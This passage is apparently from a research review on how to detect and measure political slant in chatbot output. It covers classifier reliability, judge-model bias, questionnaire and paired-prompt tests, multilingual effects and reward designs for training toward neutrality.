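Sapiro-Gheiler suggests that words such as "budget" and "pass" are typical of the majority party and "veto" of the minority, so the party associated with each word changes when control does. The Democratic majorities all came later than the Republican ones, so gradual changes in vocabulary also contribute. But outdated vocabulary alone would push accuracy towards 50%, and many of these trees scored far below that.

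A support vector machine, which weighs many words together, rarely fell below chance but lost accuracy over time. One trained on the session starting in 1997 scored 79% on the next session and 49% on the one starting in 2013. Sapiro-Gheiler found that classifiers were generally less accurate on sessions four or more years from their training data.

Researchers can reduce both problems by training on recent text from periods when each party was in power, and by checking whether the classifier responds to a speaker's political role. *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament* (2024) provides speeches from 29 national and regional parliaments, labelled separately for left–right orientation and membership of the government or opposition. Without such a check, a classifier trained on American speech from 2026, when a Republican is president, might label any criticism of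 the federal government as Democratic. A chatbot that criticised every administration equally would then seem to move right when a Democrat took office.

### New kinds of text and other countries

To measure how well classifiers work on unfamiliar kinds of text, Volf and Simko first trained each one on a single collection and tested it on the others. The most successful was based on POLITICS, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on political news. On collections with left, centre and right labels, its macro F1 averaged 81 out of 100 for text from the collection it had trained on and 46 for text from other collections. Guessing would score about 33. When it had trained on only left and right texts, the averages were 88 and 63, and guessing would score about 50.

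Training on many collections helps a classifier carry over to new ones. The researchers trained on nine of ten collections and tested on the tenth, repeating this until each had been left out once. A larger classifier, based on DeBERTa, had an average accuracy of 75 on familiar collections and 66 on the one left out. It was less accurate than the POLITICS version on familiar text but carried over better.

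Volf and Simko cite work by Cohen and Ruths in which classifiers were more than 90% accurate on tweets from politicians and politically vocal users but barely 65% accurate on tweets from ordinary users. Chatbot answers seldom argue for a party, so they are probably closer in tone to the ordinary users' tweets.

The texts in Volf and Simko's study are all in English and about American politics. Even with perfect translation, such a classifier would not be valid elsewhere, because the parties differ too. Baly and colleagues caution that the categories of left, centre and right differ between countries, even within the West. "Subsidiarity", the principle that decisions should be made as locally as possible, is a sign of right-wing politics in the European Parliament, but a classifier trained on Congress could make little use of the word. Classifying a multilingual chatbot's answers requires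 reference texts from each country whose politics it discusses.

### From human text to machine text

GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the statements in two of Volf and Simko's collections, each to express a given political position. One collection has 3,200 statements, half liberal and half conservative, averaging 62 words. The DeBERTa classifier scored 96 on it after training on the other nine collections, which were almost entirely human writing. This was its best result on a collection it had not seen. It scored 46 on the other GPT-4 collection, which includes a centre class and has statements averaging only 11 words.

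The results in the other direction were poor. Classifiers trained only on the longer GPT-4 statements scored about 99 on other statements of that kind, but averaged between 54 and 57 on the other collections, barely better than guessing. When asked for a liberal or conservative statement, GPT-4 probably wrote one with obvious cues, so the classifiers could score well without learning subtler ones. A tester who uses a chatbot's own partisan essays as reference texts should therefore confirm that the classifier also works on text by human partisans. High accuracy on those essays is weak evidence of how well the classifier works on chatbot answers intended to be neutral.

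A change in style can also change a classifier's prediction, even when the main content stays the same. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict party from 710 congressional texts. They then had three language models polish or rephrase the texts and applied the classifiers to the new versions. In an automated comparison of meaning, 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the originals.

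The classifiers' average F1 fell from 0.664 on the originals to 0.591 on the rewrites, compared with 0.490 for guessing. Rewriting removed about 40% of their advantage over guessing. The classifiers also labelled more authors as Democrats after rewriting, including many Republicans, a large shift of 1.35 standard deviations.

This result has at least two possible explanations. The classifiers may have mistaken polished prose for a sign of a Democratic author, in which case they would probably also place a chatbot's ordinary writing too far left. Alternatively, the models may have replaced words that Republicans prefer with ones that Democrats prefer, which would make the shift a real political signal. Hirst gives the example of American liberals saying "gay" where conservatives say "homosexual". Swapping one for the other would hardly affect a measure of overall meaning.

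To find out which explanation is right, a tester could have the chatbot rewrite texts by known Democrats and Republicans, then train a new classifier on the rewrites. Both parties' texts would then have the same polish, so the classifier could not use polish to tell them apart. If the new classifier no longer placed the chatbot's ordinary answers on the left, style probably caused the original result.

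### Disagreement among people and bias in the judge

All these accuracy figures depend on labels, and people often disagree about what counts as slanted. The five researchers who guessed the party behind Reddit comments had a chance-corrected agreement score of only 0.58, even though the comments came from openly partisan forums.

Judging the ideology of a chatbot's answers is harder. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three volunteers rated 100 answers from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). Their average ratings correlated at 0.626 with the average ratings from three language models, so one set of scores accounts for about 39% of the variation in the other. The researchers chose answers from the condition in which the models agreed with one another least, so the volunteers and models may agree more on other answers.

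Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a consistent difference between groups of judges. Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* that people and language models differ systematically in how they perceive slant in news. The usual remedy is a panel of judges with varied politics. For example, Ad Fontes, a company that rates news, has at least three experts from across the political spectrum score each article. When a recorded fact is available, such as the author's party or which of two users received an answer, a tester can use it as the label instead of relying on opinions.

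A language model used as a judge can also have a political lean. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three judges, from the Grok, GPT and Claude families, on one left-leaning answer, one right-leaning answer and one meant to be balanced. On a scale where positive numbers mean left, the average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5. The judges easily told the two sides apart, but they placed the balanced answer left of zero.

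The researchers chose these judges for their different leans and averaged their scores. Averaging cancels opposite leans but not a bias that the judges share, so the 15.5, which is already an average, could reflect a shared bias. Or the judges may have been right that the "balanced" answer leaned slightly left. A single control text cannot show which explanation is correct. A tester would need many texts that readers from both sides had accepted as balanced, and could then measure a chatbot's scores from the average score of those texts instead of from zero.

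Judges can also overuse the middle label, as Kennedy and colleagues found with all the commercial models they tested. A developer who used such a judge would get a reassuring result even if many of the chatbot's answers were slanted.

This insensitivity may be greater for right-slanted text. Kennedy and colleagues also asked the models to write deliberately slanted summaries of 1,000 articles, and had Gemini 3 Pro label them. It recognised 89% of GPT-5's left-slanted summaries but only 61% of its right-slanted ones. For Grok 4, the figures were 95% and 83%. Gemini put most of the summaries it mislabelled in the centre class.

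Either the models wrote weaker slant for the right, or Gemini was worse at recognising it. The experiment used only one judge, so it cannot separate these explanations. If Gemini was worse at recognising right slant, it might correctly label 89 of a chatbot's 100 left-slanted answers but only 61 of its 100 equally right-slanted ones, making the chatbot appear to lean left. Testing Gemini on equally partisan human texts from each side would show whether it recognises one side's slant better.

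### Missed slant and false alarms

A detector can miss a real slant, or it can report one where there is only an unusual style or a politically charged subject. A single accuracy figure combines the two errors, although they have opposite consequences for a developer. Haroon and colleagues' results for 408 non-political videos from news channels show that a change to the detector can reduce one error while increasing the other:

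| GPT-4o's error | Title only | Title and channel name |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal videos labelled neutral | 64% | 42% |
| Conservative videos labelled neutral | 32% | 11% |
| Neutral videos labelled liberal or conservative | 8% | 17% |

GPT-4o missed fewer partisan videos when it was given the channel's name, but it raised about twice as many false alarms. Some of the slant it missed may not have been in the videos, because they were labeled by the politics of the Twitter users who shared them. A weather report with a mostly conservative audience could count as conservative, although "neutral" might be the right label for it in a test of unidentifiable text.

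Testers need different checks for missed slant and false alarms. Adding a known slant to some answers measures only how often the detector misses it. To measure false alarms, testers need answers that readers on both sides consider balanced, in the chatbot's usual style and on a wide range of subjects. They can then change the style without changing the political content, or change the subject while keeping the treatment balanced. If either change alters the result, the detector is responding to something other than ideology.

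The false alarm rate matters most when real slant is rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 answers are slanted, and a detector catches 70% of those but also flags 10% of the neutral ones. It will flag 35 slanted answers and 95 neutral ones, so 73% of its flags will be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more slanted answers than the 15 it already misses.

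## What tests find in the text of current models

Most tests of chatbots find that their text leans left by American standards, but the results differ on how far it leans and which models lean most. In January 2025, a ranking based on four measures put Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o among the chatbots with the strongest left-wing bias. In June 2026, The Washington Post found Gemini the most balanced of the models it tested and OpenAI's the least. Google may have changed how it trains Gemini between the two tests, which also measured different things.

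### Similarity to the language of Congress

The ranking comes from *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, by David Rozado. One of its measures adapts the method that Gentzkow and Shapiro used on newspapers. Rozado had models write thousands of policy recommendations for the United States, along with comments on public figures such as senators, judges and journalists. The measure compares how often phrases from the two lists of 1,000 partisan phrases appear in this text with how often each party used them in Congress. It uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the rates are the same and grows as they differ more. Every chatbot's text was closer to the Democrats' speech than to the Republicans'.

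Rozado checked the measure on a million articles from 48 news outlets. The outlets' scores correlated at 0.80 with their AllSides ratings, so the measure ranks outlets well. The score a balanced chatbot would get is less clear. Rozado also tested two experimental models with deliberately slanted training, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. LeftwingGPT strongly favoured Democratic phrases, but RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones. Rozado suggests this may be because the Democratic list contains more everyday terms, such as "health insurance", while the Republican list includes "fiscal year" and "marine corps". If so, even a balanced text would score as left-leaning.

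Some of the prompts may have had the same effect, because one of the topics, "voting rights", is also among the phrases most typical of Democrats. Both problems affect all the models, so differences between models are more reliable than any one model's distance from zero. Rozado found a much milder lean in base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. This suggests that the training strengthens the lean, but base models often write incoherently, which could also hide a political signal.

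Two of the other measures used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label the text. It labelled most of the chatbots' policy recommendations as left-leaning and rated their comments on left-of-centre public figures as more positive than those on right-of-centre ones. The last measure, a set of three political questionnaires, also placed the chatbots left of centre on average. All these results are averages over many texts, so they don't show how often a classifier could detect the ideology of a single text. The chatbots tested, which include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an early version of Grok, are also long out of date.

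### What a questionnaire score means

Rozado's questionnaires placed the base models in the centre, while the other three measures found a mild lean to the left. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows how a questionnaire can produce a misleadingly centrist score.

Debevc and colleagues studied the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire with 62 statements. For each one, the respondent picks one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10, but keeps its formula secret. The researchers submitted 372 random sets of answers and worked out the formula from the resulting scores. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither.

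With this formula, a model that answers at random has an expected score of zero on both axes, and so does a model that always picks the first option, once the testers average over different option orders. A score near zero can therefore come from moderate views or from answers that have nothing to do with the statements. Debevc and colleagues warn against reading the near-centre scores of the smallest models they tested as centrism.

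One study gave a test of political views to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, using 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other details. On average, most of the models came out economically left-wing and socially libertarian. But the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format significantly affected the scores. Letting a model write out its reasoning before it chose an answer also changed them.

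Questionnaires remain useful for comparing the same chatbots over time, since any flaw in the scale is the same at each date. Brookings gave seven chatbots political quizzes at different dates and found that only Grok changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. But a questionnaire is weak evidence about ordinary text. A model that would give both sides' arguments in reply to an open question has to agree or disagree with each statement on a questionnaire. If it slightly prefers one side, it may choose that side nearly every time and get a strongly partisan score, even though its prose would be hard to classify politically.

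### One-sided and two-sided answers

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), The Washington Post asked models from several companies more than two dozen open questions, which let the models present both sides. The models had to answer in at most 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and gave only right-leaning arguments once. For example, one answer was that the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision, which loosened restrictions on corporate spending in elections, should be overturned. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 presented both views of the case. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*,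 Claude did so in 57% of its answers and gave only left-leaning arguments in the other 43%.

Models whose makers promote them as alternatives to liberal chatbots also leaned left. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya on conservative principles, but Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

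These shares allow a rough estimate of how detectable each model's leaning is. A mirror-image Claude would give only right-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides otherwise. Suppose an observer receives one answer from either the real Claude or the mirror image, and learns only which sides it presents. The observer can identify the source in the 43% of cases where the answer is one-sided and has to guess in the rest, so the overall accuracy is about 72%. The same calculation gives about 88% for OpenAI's model and less than 55% for Gemini. A classifier with the full text might do better, because an answer that mentions both sides can still favour one of them.

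The estimates apply only to 30-word answers, a limit that critics of the test have objected to. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Post that the test does not reflect how most people use Claude, which usually has more space for context. With only 15 words for each side, a model may well leave one out. The instructions also told the models not to give "the essay" a title, and a model could take the word "essay" as a cue to argue for one position. Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between their results and the Post's, because the Post asked each question five times and found the shares fairly stable.

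Some of the questions are also poor tests of left and right. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Scoring the other models' answers as left-leaning treats conquest as the conservative position, but many conservatives would reject that position. The scoring can also miss a real lean, because a model that described both sides and then recommended the left-wing policy every time would count as balanced.

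Asking readers whether a model's answers seem slanted avoids having to decide which arguments count as left or right. The Post took its questions from a study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who asked this of a representative sample of 10,000 Americans about answers from older models. According to Schaul, people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. Such ratings are the most direct evidence of how a chatbot comes across to readers, but they do not show what a classifier could detect, since Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols found that a program could detect differences that hundreds of readers had missed.

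### Paired prompts

A paired-prompts test usually asks for one-sided text and checks whether the model serves both sides equally well. For example, a hypothetical pair might ask for a funny story in favour of gun control and a funny story against it. The model passes if the two stories are equally funny and fails if it writes one funny story and one lecture. Even when the model passes, a reader could easily tell which story is on the left.

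Anthropic's version of the test has nine types of task, and a Claude model grades the answers. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The company attributes the gain to the model treating positions more equally when users ask for a humorous story that argues for one or ask to be convinced of one. The refusal rate also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%.

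Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its Claude 5.5 models in October, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site also tested two of those models on 36 prompt pairs, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. With so few pairs, a result of 34 is compatible with a true rate between about 81% and 99%, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's figure.

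The choice of judge can affect the score more than the choice of model does. Amayuelas and colleagues applied a grading procedure based on Anthropic's to 12,318 pairs of passages, one for a position and one against it. Three judges from different developers rated the same pairs, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. This 11.3-point spread is more than three times the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's comparison of its own models may still be sound if it used the same grader for both, but the absolute scores are less certain. Axios reported when Anthropic released the test that the company acknowledged there is no agreed definition of political bias.

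All three judges rated the same topics worst. With the judge the researchers adopted, 60–75% of pairs on gender, immigration and climate change were even-handed, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. All 11 models did worst on those three topics. When a pair was uneven, the passage in favour of the position was better 11.5 times as often as the passage against it.

On the three worst topics, the positions were support for "gender policies", "migration flows" and "environmental policies", which American readers would tend to place on the left. That fits a left-wing lean, but Amayuelas and colleagues do not interpret their results as left or right. The models may also be better at arguing for a position than against it, whatever its politics. Passages against a position contained more hedging in every language, and the models refused to write them almost three times as often as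 passages in favor.

### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

The largest of these studies used tasks that people might give a chatbot. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, collected 148,302 Swedish texts from six models in the weeks before Sweden's election of September 13, 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals, most from online voting guides, with 77 tasks such as writing a speech, letter or opinion piece. Each request came in three versions: one that called the proposal a good idea, one that called it a bad idea, and one meant to be neutral.

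Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text on a five-step scale from wholly in favour of the proposal to wholly against it, and labelled refusals separately. The researchers turned the labels into scores from +2 to −2 and averaged them to get each model's position on each proposal. For example, of Grok's 74 texts on introducing a third legal gender that were not refusals, 12 were wholly or mostly in favour, 25 were neutral and 37 were mostly or wholly against, which gave an average of −0.459.

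Given neutral requests, OpenAI's model mainly wrote balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, Claude on 31 and Grok on 9. Grok mainly wrote wholly favourable texts on 50 proposals, and Claude on 21. No model wrote mainly against any proposal.

The wording of the requests probably explains much of this approval. The researchers' example of a neutral request is for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites an argument in favour. The five models other than Grok seem to have supported whatever proposal they were asked to write about. They averaged +0.827 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.789 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals point in opposite political directions.

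Grok's lean is harder to explain in this way, because it opposed the third legal gender and supported repeal, scoring +1.922. It was also more favourable than the other models to several strict measures on migration and crime. Grok scored +1.216 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged −0.034.

The researchers then compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, although none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The scale may partly explain this result. The voting guides code each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. If a model wrote perfectly balanced text on every proposal, its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions, so the party with the mildest positions would be closest, whatever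 its politics.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the study as evidence that most models are near the centre of Swedish politics. The results support this only for averages, so they are relevant to the weak condition for neutrality but not the strong one. They also depend on Gemini's labels, which human coders had not finished checking when the study appeared.

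### How language and the user change the answers

A model that is balanced in Swedish may not be balanced in Thai. Amayuelas and colleagues measured this with the "neutral point", which is where a model's neutral passages fall, on average, between its own arguments for and against a position. The neutral point varied more between languages than between models on all 14 topics they studied, and about three times as much on AI regulation.

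Differences among passages with the same model, language and topic made up 88% of the variance. Language accounted for 62% of the rest, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%.

No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer could not correct for the lean by subtracting a fixed amount for each language. A language that moved the neutral point towards one side on democracy might move it the other way on gender. The pattern was similar across companies, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh model's results with a correlation of 0.61. An English-only test would miss this problem, and switching to another company's model would not solve it.

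Some of the effect of language could come from the translations. To estimate how much, the researchers compared neutral requests that differed only in a near-synonym, such as "about" or "concerning". Changing this word moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. A different translation would therefore have to move the neutral point much more than a synonym does to explain the whole language effect. The researchers had only one set of translations, so they could not rule this out.

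Models also change their answers when users state their politics. Törnberg and Schimmel measured a shift large enough that an observer who saw a single survey answer could tell at least 71% of the time whether the model had given it to a progressive or a conservative Republican.

The Post's test and the Swedish study do not cover this effect. The Post left personalisation off, and in the Swedish study Bruinsma and colleagues sent each request with no earlier conversation, so the results describe what a chatbot writes for a new user. Chalmers University of Technology says the researchers plan to study conversations with a history next.

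### Classifiers on generated text

Few studies have run a trained left–right classifier on text from language models. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used one on statements that models had made up. They started with 21,727 American news articles from 2012 to 2022, labelled left, centre or right. For each article, one model wrote a neutral question, and four models answered it using only the article. A program flagged every sentence in the answers that the article did not support. The share of unsupported sentences ranged from 7.8% for GPT-4o-mini to 21.3% for a small DeepSeek model.

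The researchers then trained a classifier on the left and right articles and used it to label the unsupported sentences. It labelled 67.5% of them left overall, and 63.2% left even when the article was from the right. A chatbot could summarise a source fairly and still show a political lean in the statements it adds without support from the source.

The strength of this evidence depends on the classifier. Its macro F1 was 0.74 on whole articles, and it is probably less accurate on single sentences. Random errors would only pull the result towards 50%, so they cannot explain the lean. But the classifier may tend to label any short, plain sentence as left. Running it on the supported sentences in the same answers would test this. If it also labelled two-thirds of those as left, the lean would not be specific to the invented sentences. The four models are also small and much less capable than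 current ones.

Some generated text favours the right. xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written entirely by its model Grok, as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models rate both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of government from around the world, then compared the ratings with experts' assessments of the politicians' parties. Grokipedia was particularly favourable to economically right-wing politicians and less so to socially liberal ones, while Wikipedia favoured the socially liberal.

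All four judges, including Grok itself, rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. They differed widely on how much bias there was, with DeepSeek rating 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. The comparison between the encyclopedias is therefore more reliable than the share of articles rated biased, which was 39% for Grokipedia and 29.7% for Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues also describe an earlier study that ran a classifier based on RoBERTa on both encyclopedias. The classifier placed most of the text on the left, with Grokipedia somewhat to the right of Wikipedia, but the study covered only six pairs of articles.

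The classifiers that Amayuelas and colleagues used to find the neutral point come closest to the guessing game, because they were trained on text written by the model being tested. To test a classifier, the researchers repeatedly trained it on nineteen of its twenty passages and had it score the remaining one. Given one passage from each side, such a classifier would score the one in favour higher about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

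These passages argued openly for a side because the prompt asked them to, yet the classifiers still put about a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order. Trained on so few examples, the classifiers would probably miss a subtle slant in a single neutral answer. None of these studies reports the accuracy of a classifier trained to identify a political side from a chatbot's ordinary answers, so none directly tests whether those answers are politically unidentifiable.

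## Training for neutrality and the signals left in the text

A developer can train a model toward political neutrality by rewarding it for answers that score low on a measure of slant. This may or may not make the political leaning of the model's text harder to detect, depending on what the measure captures.

The lean that this training has to remove comes partly from earlier stages. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classified samples of the training documents of three open models. The collections for the first stage of training had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the data that turned one of the models, OLMo 3, into an assistant, the ratio was 6.28 to 1 for example answers and 4.46 to 1 for comparisons between better and worse answers. The classifier missed left-leaning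 documents more often than right-leaning ones, so missed documents don't explain the imbalance. Only about 2.5% of the assistant data leaned either way, so a developer could easily overlook the imbalance. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training data correlated at 0.88 with the models' stances. Most of the models already had these stances before assistant training, and OLMo 3 kept them afterwards.

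### A classifier inside the reward

The most direct way to train for unidentifiable text is to reward text that a political classifier cannot place. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They trained a classifier on articles from ten American news outlets, labelled liberal or conservative according to the outlet, and had it judge GPT-2's text as GPT-2 wrote. At each word, the reward is based on

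−log(probability of the side that the classifier considers more likely)

If the classifier is 99% sure that the text is conservative, this value is about 0.01. If it gives each side 50%, the value is about 0.69, the highest possible. A penalty for moving too far from the original GPT-2 helps keep the text readable.

To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-2 continue prompts that mentioned a first name, a US state or a political topic, and a second classifier scored the continuations from liberal to conservative. Indirect bias is how far the scores for one kind of prompt, such as those on immigration, differ from the scores for all prompts in the same group. Direct bias compares prompts that mention Democrats or their candidate with prompts that mention Republicans or theirs. Indirect bias fell from 1.313 to 0.339, and direct bias fell from 1.074 to 0.289. For comparison, replacing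 partisan words with near-synonyms lowered indirect bias only to 1.296.

The effect on text quality is less clear. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text's words are to a reference language model, rose from 28.72 to 62.45. Such a rise usually means the text has become less fluent, but the reference models had learned from the original GPT-2's output, so part of the rise reflects only that the new text differed from that output. The 170 people who rated samples found the new text better written, at 4.93 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.33 for the original.

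The same people noticed only a small reduction in bias, from 4.72 to 4.25 out of 7, although the classifier's measure of indirect bias had fallen by about three-quarters. One likely reason is that both classifiers learned from the same collection of news articles. When one fails to identify a text's ideology, the other often will too, even if people can still tell which side the text favours. The labels were also based on the outlets, so both classifiers may have learned house style along with ideology, as BERT did in the experiment by Baly and colleagues.

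Neither bias score shows which way the text leans. If GPT-2 had written equally left-wing text in response to every prompt, both scores would have been zero. To find out whether this kind of training has worked, a tester would need to train a new classifier on reference texts that were not used in the reward.

### Scoring one answer at a time

The reward can also come from people's judgements of neutrality. In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) collected 300 human-written answers on sensitive subjects such as the drinking age. Annotators rated each answer from 0 to 5, using a standard adapted from Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Under this standard, a good answer describes the main views fairly and does not present opinions as facts.

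The researchers first trained PaLM 2, an older Google model, on the 132 best answers, then used all 300 ratings to build a reward model for reinforcement learning. On 1,190 new questions, an automated rater judged about 40% of the original PaLM 2's answers neutral. Written instructions raised this to about 80%, training on the best answers to 97%, and reinforcement learning to 99%. Reinforcement learning mainly improved the content, raising the share of answers with supporting details from 60% to 85% and the share that avoided oversimplification from 69% to 91%. The model did equally well on 30 topics that were not in the training data.

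Even with a score of 99%, someone could still place the answers politically, because the rater checks each answer separately for fair coverage. One published example is about gerrymandering, the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. According to the answer, some people see it as a legitimate way to ensure that all voices are heard, while others see it as "a form of voter suppression". Both views are included, but the critics' view comes second and in the critics' own vocabulary. That could be a coincidence in one answer, but it would be a political signal if the model consistently put the left's view last.

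### Political Consistency Training

Comparing answers about matching left-wing and right-wing subjects can reveal such patterns. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, by Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley, uses this comparison to measure what it calls covert political bias. A model has this bias if it treats the two sides unequally, even if it never states an opinion. The researchers list 38 techniques in seven categories:

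| Category | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | 5 | Citing only studies that support one side |
| Framing and emphasis | 8 | Putting an unwelcome point in the middle of a paragraph |
| Linguistic manipulation | 8 | Writing that one side "noted" something and the other "claimed" it |
| Agency and causality | 7 | Blaming one side's failures on character and the other's on circumstances |
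| Sourcing and authority | 5 | Calling one source respected and another partisan |
| Rhetorical deflection | 3 | Answering a criticism by pointing to the same fault in an opponent |
| Epistemic double standards | 2 | Demanding more proof for one side's claims |

Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as labor unions and the Chamber of Commerce. For each pair, they ask the model to describe or argue why each subject is good, bad, right or wrong, wording each request five ways. This produces 1,000 pairs of answers, which two AI judges score.

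The sentiment judge compares the two answers in a pair, using the list of techniques as a guide. It gives 0 if it finds no asymmetry, 1 if the asymmetry is slight and 2 if it is frequent or obvious. The researchers convert the average into a percentage called sentiment consistency, where 100% means no asymmetry in any pair.

The helpfulness judge scores each answer separately, from 0 to 2, for how fully it does what the user asked. The average, again as a percentage, is called helpfulness consistency, though it doesn't compare the two sides. A model that helped one side fully and the other not at all would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped both.

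### The reward and why its terms are multiplied

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts. Half asked for one side of an argument, such as the case for a particular left-wing policy. A judge scored each answer to these prompts from 0 to 5 for helpfulness, and the reward rose with the score from −4 to +2. A refusal received −2.

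The other half are open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote two comparison answers, called anchors. It wrote one as a left-wing activist pretending to be neutral, and the other as a right-wing activist doing the same. The judge places Qwen's answer on a scale from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor), and also scores its substance from 0 to 2. The reward is then

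reward = balance points × substance points

A balanced answer gets 4 balance points, a somewhat slanted one gets 2 and a strongly slanted one gets 1. An answer that gives evidence and reaches a real conclusion gets 3 substance points, one with some substance but only a vague conclusion gets 1, and an empty or broken one gets 0.

The table compares this rule with one that adds the points together:

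| Answer | Points multiplied | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with a real conclusion | 12 | 7 |
| Somewhat slanted, with a real conclusion | 6 | 5 |
| Balanced, with a vague conclusion | 4 | 5 |
| Strongly slanted, with a real conclusion | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced but empty | 0 | 4 |

Multiplying the points gives a balanced answer with no content a score of zero, so the model cannot earn a reward by avoiding the subject. Adding them would give that answer more than half of the maximum.

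This reward has a different aim from making a text's political side unidentifiable. A somewhat slanted answer with a real conclusion scores higher than a balanced answer with a vague one, although a verdict on a politician may show a reader which side the author is on. Neither judge compares two of Qwen's answers during training, so any gain in equal treatment comes from holding each side's answers to the same standard.

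### Results for the trained model and for commercial ones

Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the judge during training, so the researchers used GPT-5.5 to judge the results. The last column gives scores on Anthropic's public set of paired prompts, which the researchers used as an outside test for some of the models.

| Model | Helpfulness consistency | Sentiment consistency | Average | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
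| Qwen3-14B, original | 51.6% | 20.9% | 36.3% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 95.1% | 61.5% | 78.3% | 98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 87.6% | 47.4% | 67.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 38.0% | 57.2% | 90% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.0% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 40.5% | 56.6% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.8% | 33.2% | 56.0% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 39.3% | 51.8% | 90% |
| Grok 4.3 | 71.5% | 25.2% | 48.4% | 53% |

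The trained model had the highest average with each of the four judges tested. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the trained model's sentiment consistency was 45.2% instead of 61.5% when DeepSeek V4 Pro was the judge.

Helpfulness consistency was 95.1%, so even if the model helped one side perfectly, its average for the other side could be no lower than about 90%. Sentiment consistency was 61.5%, which means the judge found unequal wording in at least 38% of pairs, and in as many as 77% if every case was slight. The same model scored 98% for even-handedness, so a model with a near-perfect result on that test can still often use different rhetoric for the two sides.

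A low sentiment score does not show that a model leans left. The judge records which side each asymmetry favours, but the percentage is calculated without this information. A model that favoured each side in half of the pairs would score the same as one that always favoured the left.

In a separate test, the researchers had the models choose between US policy proposals and placed each model on a scale with simulated politicians, where Joe Biden was at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. Training moved Qwen from −8.1 to −5.0. Its choices were still closer to the Democrats' position, even though it now wrote about the two sides more equally.

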